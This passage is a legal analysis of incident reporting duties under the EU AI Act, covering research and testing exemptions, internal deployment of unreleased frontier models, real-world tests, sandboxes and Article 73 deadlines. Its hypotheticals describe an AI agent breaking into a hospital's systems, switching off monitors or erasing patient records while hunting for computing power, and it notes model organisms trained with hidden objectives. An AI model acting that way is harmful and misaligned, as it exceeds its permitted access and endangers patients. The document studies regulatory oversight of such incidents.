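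Pistillo takes two tests from these definitions:

- **Scale.** Is the work at laboratory scale and under controlled conditions?
- **Purpose.** Is it aimed at something other than improving AI capabilities, products or the process of training them?

He suggests that "model organisms" would pass both. Researchers deliberately train these models to misbehave, for instance by giving them a hidden objective, to study the misbehaviour safely. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers, would pass too. In one such project, OpenAI trained small models similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their internal connections to zero, which made the computations easier to follow. Finding a way to use computer chips more efficiently would count as product-oriented, as would a new training method that fixes weaknesses in a current system.

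As Pistillo acknowledges, the scale test is flawed because some scientific research is enormous. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is not a product, and the paper announcing its discovery of the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors. EU data-protection law describes scientific research without mentioning scale. AI also has no equivalent of the tonne as a measure of scale. The Act's computing threshold for systemic risk is not a clear substitute, because a model above it could still exist only for science.

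The purpose test is hard to apply because scientific findings often end up in products. If an AI system invents a new way for models to learn, and its developer then uses the method in its next commercial model, it is unclear whether the original work was science or product development. Meszaros and colleagues add that researchers often can't tell in advance, and that some public funders require universities to have commercial partners from the start.

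"Controlled conditions" may be the most useful part of the comparison for a system that has already caused harm. The EU's chemicals agency interprets the phrase to mean that measures are in place to minimise or control exposure and risk, so an accident would not automatically disqualify an experiment. But a laboratory that gave an experimental AI agent open internet access and no supervision could hardly claim that its conditions were controlled.

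The AI Office doesn't have to follow the analogy with chemicals law, however. The purpose test is safer to rely on than the size test, because Article 2(6) contains the words "sole purpose" and nothing in the AI Act limits the size of an experiment.

A definition of research may come from data-protection law. The Commission proposed one in November 2025, as part of a Digital Omnibus separate from the one that amended the AI Act. It would include technological development and research that also serves a commercial interest. According to Wyber, some members of the European Parliament want to confirm that building and testing AI can count as research, while others want to exclude it. Marina Kaljurand, one of the two lead members, would limit the definition to autonomous work in the public interest.

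A company could call a project research under the Commission's broad definition and still fail the AI Act's "sole purpose" test if the project also served its products. Stakeholders have asked the Commission to explain how both exemptions work in practice, according to its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### When researchers publish their models

Wernick and Meding argue that ordinary academic habits can bring university research under the Act, because AI researchers usually publish more than a paper. They also upload their code and models to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and sometimes put a working demonstration online. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, encourages them to share code and models.

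Uploading a model may count as placing it on the market, even if it is free. The research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions only systems and models "put into service", so Wernick and Meding read it as covering use inside a research institution or by a direct collaborator, but not publication. Meszaros and colleagues read it more broadly and would also exempt a system placed on the market solely for research.

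One good objection to the strict reading is that placing on the market requires a "commercial activity", and a doctoral student who uploads a model once is not obviously in business. Another is that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of science. Wernick and Meding reply that EU product law understands commercial activity broadly and that even non-profit bodies can carry it out. They are right, but under the Commission's guide to product law, whether an activity is commercial also depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies a product and what they intend. By that standard, a one-off research upload is probably not commercial, but a company's research department that regularly publishes models to attract developers might well be engaged in commercial activity.

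To reduce the risk, Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish models rather than complete systems, and to state that the model is only for research and not for high-risk uses. They admit this advice does not work well for general-purpose models. It also won't help a company that labels something "research only" while developing it for sale.

The consequences for incident reporting are much smaller than the title *Beware!* might suggest. A university that publishes an ordinary image classifier has no duty to report incidents, whether or not the Act applies. It would have that duty only if it published a model with systemic risk or, from December 2027, a high-risk system. A free online demonstration that ranks job applicants could be high-risk, so a university should decide who would report incidents before putting one online.

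### One model from training to release

Suppose a company in Dublin develops a general-purpose model using enough computing power for it to count as posing systemic risk. The company plans to sell the model, so it cannot rely on the exemption in Article 2(6). The model, working as an agent, gets into a hospital's computers and switches off the monitors, and a patient dies.

The table shows whether the company has to report the death under Article 55, depending on when the death occurs. The last column uses the less likely reading, under which releasing a model also creates a duty to report earlier incidents.

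| Stage begins | What the company does | Article 2(8) exemption | Report, if duties cover only later incidents | Report, if release brings in earlier incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Trains the model | Secure | No | Yes, after release |
| 3 May 2027 | Runs safety evaluations in a closed environment | Secure | No | Yes, after release |
| 7 June 2027 | Lets outside experts attack the model | Doubtful, but probably holds | Probably not | Yes, after release |
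| 5 July 2027 | Gives twenty EU customers a free preview | Doubtful, and probably over | Probably yes | Yes |
| 6 September 2027 | Releases the model to the public | Over | Yes | Yes |

**Training.** The company first trains the model on a huge amount of data (pre-training) and then refines its behaviour (post-training). Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, lists both as activities outside the Act. Pistillo's memorandum more cautiously suggests that Article 2(8) might cover only some stages of development. But the article covers "any" development activity, which seems to include all of training.

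**Safety evaluation.** Article 2(8) explicitly exempts testing, but not real-world testing. If the model breaks out of its closed environment and causes harm at the hospital, the evaluation does not necessarily become a real-world test, because that term covers testing a system for its intended purpose, and breaking into a hospital was not the intended purpose. The exemption therefore probably still applies. This is an odd result, because the company would have had more duties if it had planned a careful trial with the hospital.

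Outside red-teamers are experts who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The company gives them access so they can test the model, not use it for their own business, though this looks like supplying it to someone else. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, does not treat handing over pre-production units for testing as placing them on the market. The company's argument that it has not placed the model on the market is weaker if the testers can also use the model for their ordinary work, or if it signs up thousands of testers who closely resemble customers.

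Giving customers a preview probably ends the exemption for research and testing, because they now have the model for use in their businesses. Offering the preview for free and calling it a beta makes no difference. The company could argue that the customers are only testing the model, but that would be difficult if one of them had connected it to a hospital network. If the company gave the preview only to customers in the United States, it would not yet have placed the model on the EU market, so it would probably not have to report a death in the United States under Article 55.

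Public release ends the exemption for this model from 6 September, including for further tests of it. If the company repeats the May evaluation in October and the same accident happens, it must report the death. Work on a genuinely new successor model can still be exempt.

According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. If the Dublin company's staff start using the new model for ordinary work during a similar period before release, the exemption may end earlier than the table suggests.

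A company that wants to rely on the exemption in Article 2(8) should keep dated records of who had access to the model and what they were allowed to do with it. Without those records, it may be unable to show that an incident happened during a test rather than a preview.

### The case for exempting early work

The main argument for the exemptions is freedom of science, which recital 25 mentions. Most experiments never become products, and researchers would waste a lot of time if they had to prepare risk-management files and technical documentation for each one. Wernick and Meding point out that universities often lack the money and legal expertise to do this.

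Overly strict rules may also push researchers to countries with looser ones, as Meszaros and colleagues warn. Europe could then end up importing products from places where nobody supervised the research. The EU is trying to attract scientists through its Choose Europe for Science package, which Wyber reports is approaching 1 billion euros.

Nor are exempt projects free of all law. Article 2(8) requires them to follow other EU law, such as the rules on personal data.

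These are good reasons to spare a laboratory from writing lengthy documentation about a prototype, but much weaker reasons to exempt it from reporting a death. Serious incidents are rare in most research, a short report takes much less work than a full compliance file, and scientists can remain free to run experiments while having to report serious harm. Lawmakers could have exempted early work from the documentation rules and still required incident reports, but Articles 2(6) and 2(8) remove both requirements.

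## Models used only inside the company that built them

The exemption for development work ends when a company puts its system into service, which can happen before it has any customers. For example, engineers might finish a coding agent that their colleagues then use every day to write the company's software. The company could hardly call this testing, because the agent is being used for real work, but the model behind it may not be released for months, or ever.

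Researchers call this *internal deployment*. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it, once the system works and produces something of value. Unlike California's law on frontier models, the AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to it.

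On the most convincing reading of the AI Act, a company must report serious incidents involving an unreleased frontier model once its staff in the EU use the model for real work. If only staff in California use it, the company probably doesn't have to report them.

### How far companies rely on their own models

Leading AI companies do much of their work with their own models. At the start of 2026, Kwon and Casper cited an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. Amodei has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". At OpenAI, Sam Altman set a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Google DeepMind built a coding agent, AlphaEvolve, on its Gemini models. Pistillo reports the company's claim that the agent improved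 its data centres, its chip design and the training of the Gemini models.

These examples are evidence of heavy reliance on AI, though not necessarily on unreleased AI. If an Anthropic engineer uses the same Claude that customers buy, there is no difficulty, because that model is already on the EU market. Pistillo reports a "common intuition" among researchers that the models companies use internally are often the most capable at any given time. That is plausible, since a company must finish a model before selling it and has good reason to use it in the meantime.

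An unreleased model can also be more dangerous than the version customers eventually get. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A company may also let an internal agent change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A public chatbot that refuses harmful requests and has no access to the company's servers has far fewer ways to cause a serious incident.

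### Is the model really unreleased?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. As a result, the Commission may consider a model already released even though the company thinks of it as internal.

If a company releases a model in March and keeps training a stronger version for its own staff, the staff version still counts as the released model. So does a helpful-only version. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 applies to these versions whether or not internal use alone would bring a model under the Act.

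The Commission admits that it can be hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, for instance when a provider merges models or distils one into another (trains a new model on an older one's outputs). Anyone judging an incident should still first establish which pre-training run produced the model. The legal argument over internal use concerns models from a new run that no one outside the company has used.

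### Four routes to coverage

Pistillo finds four ways the Act might apply to a system that a company uses only internally. All four are based on Article 2(1), which sets out whom the Act covers.

The most straightforward argument that the Act covers internal use rests on its definition of *putting into service*, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company that supplies a system for its own use is dealing only with itself, so the definition must cover some internal use, even though the word "supply" might suggest two parties. The intended purpose can be writing the company's own code. This argument is convincing for any company whose staff use the system in the EU.

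Pistillo also considers a broad reading of *placing on the market*, under which a company could place a system on the market by giving it to its own staff. The definition requires supply for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU deforestation regulation expressly includes "use in the business of the operator or trader itself".

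He has doubts about this reading, and they seem justified. If using a tool in one's own office places it on the market, the separate term "putting into service" adds almost nothing. The deforestation regulation also counts against this reading, because its definition explicitly includes own use and the AI Act's does not.

A third possibility is that the company's European staff make it a *deployer*. The Act applies to deployers located in the EU, wherever the provider built the system. Pistillo suggests that if a Californian company gives its coding agent to engineers in Dublin, the engineers could be deployers. The company is the more natural candidate, because the engineers use the agent under its authority.

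The last possibility is the rule about *output* used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an AI research agent abroad and shares the results with its European staff, who use them in their work.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a short summary of Pistillo's memorandum, describes Article 2(1) as a "clear-cut rule" that covers internal systems. But it also calls whether they are covered an open question, which is more accurate.

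Even if these arguments succeed, they may not lead to an incident report. All but the market placement argument concern AI *systems*, and the Act requires incident reports only for high-risk systems. An internal coding agent is not normally high-risk, so Article 73 would not apply to it even after December 2027.

By contrast, a company that builds a new hiring tool after that date and uses it to rank applicants for jobs at its Dublin office is the provider of a high-risk system and has to report serious incidents, even if it never sells the tool. For coding and research agents, the duty to report depends on Article 55, which applies to providers of *models*.

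### Does using a model place it on the market?

The argument against coverage rests on the wording of Article 2(1)(a). It applies to companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. A company that just uses its own model has not placed it on the market in the ordinary sense. On this reading, the Act covers the coding agent in Dublin but not the model it runs on, so Article 55 does not apply.

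The reply relies on recital 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces. The recital deals with providers that build their own model into their own system. If the provider puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Applied to an internal agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. A bare model is of little use to staff, so the company adds an interface, tools and permissions. The result is an AI system. The European Commission takes the same view of AI agents, which it says typically contain a general-purpose model and constitute a system.
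2. The company lets its staff in the EU use the system for real work, which puts the system into service.
3. Under recital 97, the model inside it now counts as placed on the market.
4. If the model poses systemic risk, the company has to report serious incidents under Article 55.

Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be perverse, because the Act would cover an internal tool built on a weak, specialised model but not an agent built on the most capable model in the world. This is a fair point about the Act in general, but it matters less for incident reporting, because most specialised tools are not subject to a reporting duty either.

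The company could rely on the exclusion in Article 3(63) for models used in research, development or prototyping before release. According to recital 97, those activities must be the model's "sole purpose". An agent that also writes the company's billing software has another purpose, so the exclusion doesn't cover it.

This argument is harder to dismiss for an agent that only does AI research. The word "sole" appears in the recital but not in the article, and an agent that designs training runs is literally a model used for research and development. Pistillo would presumably answer that the exclusion lasts only until market placement, and that recital 97 treats the agent as placed on the market the day it goes into service, but the whole case would then depend on the recital.

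Relying on recital 97 is a weakness because that recital, like recital 109, cannot override an article. Pistillo treats it only as an aid to interpreting one. A company's lawyers would reply that the words "on the Union market" need no interpretation, and that an office in Dublin is not a market in the ordinary sense.

The Commission's guidelines repeat the rule in recital 97, so the AI Office is likely to follow it. A company that disagrees would probably have to make its case in court.

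### The exception for purely internal processes

Under Recital 97, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

A model that tidies up the minutes of staff meetings probably qualifies for the exemption, but one that decides which posts a social network's users see does not, because the service depends on it and it processes personal data about millions of people. A model that writes nearly all the code for a chatbot is somewhere in between, since the company could presumably still supply the chatbot without it, only more slowly. The Act does not define "essential", so whether the word covers such a model depends on how strictly one reads it.

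Frontier companies probably cannot use the exception. The recital also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, therefore adds the condition that the model must not pose systemic risk. The duty to report incidents under Article 55 applies only to models that do pose systemic risk, so if the Commission is right, the exception can never remove that duty.

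Some legal advice leaves this condition out. The law firm Weil's guide, *Are you a GPAI model provider*, says the Act generally does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, on just two conditions: the model is not essential for a product or service, and it does not affect individuals' rights. This is reasonable advice for the owner of a smaller model, but the missing condition is the one that matters most to a frontier company.

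The Commission's July 2025 guidelines made the position less clear. One of their examples of placing a model on the market is a company using it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service to third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo quotes this example only up to "internal processes", which makes it sound broader than it is. In full, it covers the internal uses that the exception in recital 97 leaves out, but it does not mention systemic risk. The Commission uses much the same wording in its FAQ on the guidelines.

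The guidelines only give examples, and the recital still treats models with systemic risk separately, so a company would have a weak argument that the Commission has dropped the systemic-risk condition. The Commission could have removed the doubt with one more sentence in the guidelines.

### One model in California and Dublin

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a frontier model from scratch and builds it into an agent that runs AI experiments. Nobody outside the company has access. While searching for spare computing power, the agent breaks into a hospital server in Ghent and permanently erases patient records. The harm is serious enough to report, so the only question is whether the Act covers the model.

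If only staff in California use the agent, the company probably does not have to report, because it has not used the agent in the EU or supplied it to anyone there. The argument that the agent's output was used in the EU is also weak, because being harmed by the agent's actions, as the hospital was, is not the same as using its output.

The AI Office's best argument would come from the guidelines, which mention internal processes that affect "the rights of natural persons in the Union" and do not require the process to run there. That wording could cover the patients in Ghent. But the guidelines' example still has to fit the definition in Article 3(9), which requires someone to make the model available on the EU market, and a break-in does not meet that requirement.

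Now the company gives the agent to a team of eight engineers in Dublin, who use it for their daily work. That puts the system into service in the EU, so under recital 97 the model counts as placed on the market. If the break-in happens after that, the company should report it, even though somebody in San Francisco started the experiment. The duty in Article 55 is tied to the model and has no exception for incidents that begin abroad.

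| Who uses the agent | Does the Act cover the agent? | Does it cover the model? | Must the company report the Ghent incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in California only | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Staff in California, who send its research results to Dublin | Probably, because of the output | Probably not | Probably not |
| Staff in California and one team in Dublin | Yes | Probably | Probably |
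| Staff in California, who also need it to run a service for EU customers | Arguably | Arguably | Unclear, but reporting is safer |

Sending research results to Dublin is not enough to bring the model under the Act, because recital 97 requires the provider to put the system into service, which for a company's own use means using it in the EU. The last row is unclear because the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if it is essential for a service to third parties, but don't specify where the company has to run it.

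As the rule is worded, whether the AI Office hears about an incident at a hospital in Ghent can depend on eight user accounts in Dublin. That is a bit absurd, and the rule also gives companies a reason to keep their newest models away from European staff.

If the Dublin team is only testing the agent, Article 2(8) may still exempt the work. Article 2(6) could apply if the company built the agent solely for scientific research, but experiments meant to improve the company's next commercial model would not count as such research.

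The company might also argue that its use of the agent is not "in the Union" because the agent runs on servers in Oregon. Pistillo notes that the meaning of those words remains unclear. The user's location seems the more sensible test, since otherwise a company could avoid the Act by renting servers abroad.

Dated access records are useful here too, because they would show when the Dublin team first got the agent and what for.

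### What the AI Office can find out

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how EU and American rules deal with internal deployment: unclear scope, compliance checks designed for products that stay the same, and a lack of information for regulators.

They read the EU Act's scope much as Pistillo does. They think it covers most general-purpose models in operational internal use, because companies have to build them into systems first, but they describe key boundaries as untested. They also point out that the Code of Practice lets companies define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. A company cannot use this freedom to decide whether the Act applies to it, but it could class internal use as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards, which would make an incident more likely.

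Compliance is hard to check for an internal system because the system can change every day. Customers want stable versions of the models they buy, but a company's own engineers can retrain an internal model on the company's code or connect it to new tools whenever they like. The Code requires a company to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, for instance because it has gained tools or computing power. But the company judges what is material, and it may skip reassessment for each of ten small changes that together produce a much more capable system.

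Gradual change makes it difficult to say when testing ended, which complicates incident reporting. A team might try an agent on a few minor bugs in January and depend on it completely by June, without anyone launching it. If the agent causes serious harm in March, the company will call its use a test and the AI Office may call it deployment. Kwon and Casper observe that there may be "no single triggering moment", which makes it hard to apply a law whose duties begin at a specific moment.

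The last gap Kwon and Casper identify is a lack of information about internal models. Customers complain about released models, researchers test them and journalists write about them, but an internal model produces none of these signals. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American regulators have inspectors on site. They write that for models that stay internal, the AI Office mainly receives the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. The company has to submit a detailed report on a particular model only when it places that model on the market. The Office can ask for more information if it knows what to ask for.

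This part of their analysis doesn't quite fit with the rest. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, as they argue when discussing scope, the company also owes the AI Office the detailed report. If it doesn't count, the Act requires neither that report nor incident reports. Yet they also write that the Code's incident reporting applies "even if a model is never released". That can be right only if the Act already covers the model, since the Code cannot extend the Act. In practice there is still an information gap, because a company that reads the Act as excluding internal use will send neither document, and the Office may never find out that there was anything to send.

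Providers must notify the Commission about a model that will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and under the guidelines they should estimate the computing power they will use before the large pre-training run begins. The Office could therefore learn of a model months before anyone uses it. However, the Commission's questions and answers describe the duties during development as applying to models "intended for" the market. A company that never plans to release its model could claim it has nothing to notify, unless using the model internally counts as placing it on the market.

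### What no court or authority has decided

No court has ruled on whether a company places a model on the market by using it internally. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

On 29 August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, confirmed that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the first request concerned systemic risk. Like the Office's questions about test incidents, these requests do not establish whether the Act covers an unreleased model.

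The Commission may eventually have to take a position on whether the Act covers models used only internally. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's new powers include evaluating models before release. If it tried to evaluate such an internal model, the company could object that the Act does not apply, and the dispute might end up in court.

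Until then, a company whose EU staff work with an unreleased frontier model should plan to report incidents. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope". An unnecessary report takes some time and perhaps causes some embarrassment, but failing to report could bring a large fine.

In a judgment on recital 97, the Court could accept that internal use places a model on the market and still leave open what "in the Union" means for a model on American servers, or when a trial becomes real use. The second question may cause more trouble in practice, because the company keeps the records that would show when the trial ended.

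## Real-world tests and regulatory sandboxes

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts most work before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For example, if a hospital tries a developer's unfinished software on patients, the Act can apply to the trial. Real-world testing is the only pre-release work for which the Act expressly requires companies to report serious incidents.

The duty to report incidents in real-world tests covers only high-risk systems, such as software for recruiters, schools and emergency departments. It does not apply to most tests of frontier models, and it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

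### What counts as a real-world test

Article 3(57) defines *testing in real-world conditions* as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Its purpose must be to gather reliable data and to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For example, a company that runs its CV-screening software on a thousand old applications in its own office is doing a laboratory test, while a bank that uses the software for two months to help choose this year's trainees is doing a real-world test.

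A real-world test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, provided the company meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, which are test programmes supervised by an authority, and Article 60 covers tests outside them. A company that skips a condition may therefore have released its system unintentionally, even if it calls the project a pilot, and would then have all the duties of a provider.

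### The conditions in Article 60

A company can run a real-world test at any time before release, alone or with a future customer. The main conditions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets out in full, are these:

- The company writes a test plan and submits it to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. The plan covers the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring.
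- The authority approves the test and the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, its silence counts as approval, unless national law has no such rule.
- The company registers the test in an official database.
- The company has an establishment or a legal representative in the EU.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The company can add up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
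- The people on whom the company tests the system give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- Qualified people at the company and at the customer oversee the test.
- Staff can effectively reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.

The company must also protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and sign an agreement with the customer on who is responsible for what.

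Participants must give consent before the test begins. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, the company must first explain the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. The only exception is for law enforcement, where asking for consent might make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not negatively affect the people involved.

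A test can begin without any official having read the plan, which makes the approval rule weaker than it looks. Under Article 71(4), only the authorities and the Commission can see a test's registration unless the company agrees to make it public, so an injured patient may be unable to look up whether a pilot was an approved test.

### Reporting an incident during a test

Under Article 60(7), the company must report any serious incident it identifies during the test to the national market surveillance authority, "in accordance with Article 73". This provision is necessary because Article 73 by itself covers only systems already on the market.

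The company must also mitigate the problem immediately. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it can, or end it. It needs a procedure for promptly recalling the system if it ends the test this way, and it must notify the authority when it suspends or ends a test.

"Serious incident" has the same meaning here as elsewhere in the Act, so the company does not have to report a near miss under paragraph 7. It must notify the authority of the test's final outcomes, which might reveal a near miss. The authority can also demand information and carry out unannounced inspections. Under Article 76, it can suspend the test, end it or require changes after learning of a serious incident from the company or anyone else.

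Article 60(9) makes the company liable for damage during the test under ordinary EU and national liability law. The authority does not take on that liability by approving the plan.

### What happens in a sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. The work may include tests in the real world as well as in a laboratory. Under the 2026 amendments, each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline.

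Article 57 is stricter than Article 73 in one way, because it covers risk as well as harm. Under paragraph 11, any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights "shall result in an adequate mitigation" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). If effective mitigation is impossible, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the company's participation, and it must inform the AI Office of any suspension.

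Suppose a company tests exam-marking software on mock exams in a sandbox, and the software gives dyslexic pupils lower marks for the same answers. The marks don't count, so no pupil has lost a university place and there is probably no serious incident. The authority can still make the company fix the software or stop the test.

Paragraph 11 doesn't separately require the company to report such a risk, presumably because the authority is already supervising the work. That may be enough if the supervision is close. If the sandbox includes a real-world test of a high-risk system, the authorities must also check compliance with Article 60, though they can waive its six-month limit, and any serious incident must then be reported under Article 60(7).

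Companies in a sandbox remain liable for any damage they cause to others, but they gain some protection from fines. If a company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for infringing the AI Act. A company that hid a patient's injury from the authority would struggle to show good faith and would probably lose this protection.

### The deadlines in Article 73

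Article 73 sets three time limits, all of which run from when the company becomes aware of the serious incident.

| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider has to report immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it has to report as soon as it suspects a link.

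When a company "becomes aware" is less obvious, but the safer course is to count from the day it knows about the harm and has some reason to connect it with its system. An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a company could argue that it was not aware of one until its engineers had finished investigating. But a slow investigation would then postpone the deadline, which would make the time limits almost meaningless. Article 73(5) also lets a provider file an incomplete report first and a complete one later, which would hardly be necessary if the time limit started only after the investigation.

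The wording is also unclear about whose knowledge counts. The time limits run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The mention of the deployer probably refers to cases where the deployer has to file the report itself, and the European Commission counts from the provider's own awareness in its draft guidance. But it could also mean that a hospital's knowledge starts the time limit for the company that provides its software.

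Under the same draft, a deployer should tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. If two days is too short to find out whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible, the Commission still wants an initial report.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such changes include updating the software of the components involved, editing log files and overwriting training data.

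During a test, the duty to mitigate immediately can conflict with the duty to preserve evidence, because fixing a dangerous bug may destroy the evidence of it. The company can satisfy both duties by switching the system off and keeping an exact copy with its logs. If it wants to patch the system and continue the test, it should tell the authority first.

The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted.

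### Is the Commission's guidance final?

The European Commission's guidance on reporting serious AI incidents still seems to be a draft. The accompanying notice, *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

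The draft is unfinished, and several of its lists of examples end in a bracketed ellipsis. It also gives machinery as an example of a product subject to Article 73, which is out of date. It is still the best available indication of how authorities will read the article, but a company should treat its 24-hour limits as the Commission's opinion rather than as law.

### When another law already requires a report

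If another EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty on a provider, Article 73(9) requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Article 73(10) sets the same limit for medical devices.

The Commission applies paragraph 9 to banks and other financial firms, and to critical infrastructure such as water, gas and electricity. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, operators of essential services must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. So the operator may have to report sooner than under the AI Act, but to a different authority.

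One of the draft's examples is an AI system that decides which districts lose power during a shortage. If it uses a stand-in for household income and keeps cutting off poorer areas, the provider has to report the discrimination under Article 73, while the power cuts are covered by the other laws.

The Commission's draft seems to go too far in limiting Article 73 reports on critical-infrastructure systems to fundamental rights on the grounds that other laws cover those sectors. Paragraph 9 limits reporting in this way only if the *provider* is subject to an equivalent duty. A grid operator is subject to NIS2, but the small software firm that sold it the system may not be. According to the same draft, such a provider should treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident under the AI Act if the operator has reported it under NIS2. That advice makes little sense if the provider never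 has to report disruptions.

A software supplier with no reporting duty of its own should therefore not rely on its customer's duty. If both the supplier and the operator report, the Commission's draft form at least lets the authorities connect the two reports. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that the form has a field for information about other incident reports.

### A patient harmed in a hospital pilot

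Suppose a company in Utrecht develops software that ranks the patients waiting in an emergency department by urgency. Annex III lists emergency triage systems, so the software is high-risk. The company wants to try it in a Dutch hospital in early 2028, when the high-risk rules for Annex III apply. For now, the table covers only the case in which the software is not a medical device.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | What follows under the Act |
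|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The company submits its test plan | The authority has 30 days to answer |
| 9 February | The 30 days end without an answer | The test counts as approved, if Dutch law allows this |
| 14 February | The pilot begins | It must end by mid-August unless the company extends it |
| 3 March | The software ranks a man with a heart attack as non-urgent, and he waits four hours | His lasting heart damage is serious harm to health |
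| 6 March | A doctor reviewing the case suspects the ranking | The hospital should tell the company within 24 hours |
| 7 March | The company hears about it and switches the software off | The clock starts, and the company notifies the authority that it has suspended the test |
| 9 March | Logs show that the software ignored an abnormal heart trace | The company must report immediately |
| 13 March | The patient dies | The 10-day limit for deaths now applies |
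| 17 March | | Last day to report the death, counting from 7 March |
| 22 March | | Last day to report if the patient had survived |

A nurse made the final decision to let the man wait, but that does not excuse the company, because indirect harm also counts. The company might have a better argument if the department was so full that he would have waited four hours regardless of the software. It has until the investigation to prove that, but it must report the incident once the logs show a reasonable likelihood that the software contributed to the harm.

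The company should count the ten days from 7 March, not from the patient's death on 13 March. Counting from the death would make the deadline 23 March, a day later than if he had lived, and lawmakers can't have intended that. A very cautious company would count from 6 March, in case the period starts when the hospital knows. The choice should not matter in practice, because the report was due on 9 March.

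There are two complications, and both are likely to come up in a real hospital.

One condition of Article 60 is consent, with no exception for emergencies. A man having a heart attack cannot be expected to read an information sheet, and an unconscious patient cannot agree to anything. If the hospital let the software rank patients who had not consented, the company did not meet all the conditions and may have released a high-risk system without the required checks. It would still have to report the death, but releasing the system without those checks would be a much more serious problem than reporting late.

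Software that assesses patients' symptoms will often be a medical device, and for medical devices Article 73(10) limits incident reports to breaches of fundamental rights obligations. Article 60(7) leaves unclear whether this limit also applies during a test. It requires providers to report "any serious incident", which may mean that it adopts only the deadlines and procedure of Article 73. But it also requires them to report "in accordance with Article 73", which could equally include that article's exceptions.

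The reading with the exceptions seems better, because Article 60 leaves other EU and national law on testing such products in place. On that reading, the company must report the man's death under medical-device law but doesn't have to report it under the AI Act. The draft guidance doesn't settle the question, because its space for an example about medical devices is blank. Until somebody does, sending the same report to both authorities is an easy precaution.

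### What changed in 2026

Article 60 originally covered only Annex III systems. The European Union's amending regulation extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. A toymaker can now test an AI safety component with children under Article 60, which requires it to report incidents. The extension adds much less reporting for medical devices if the narrower reading above is right.

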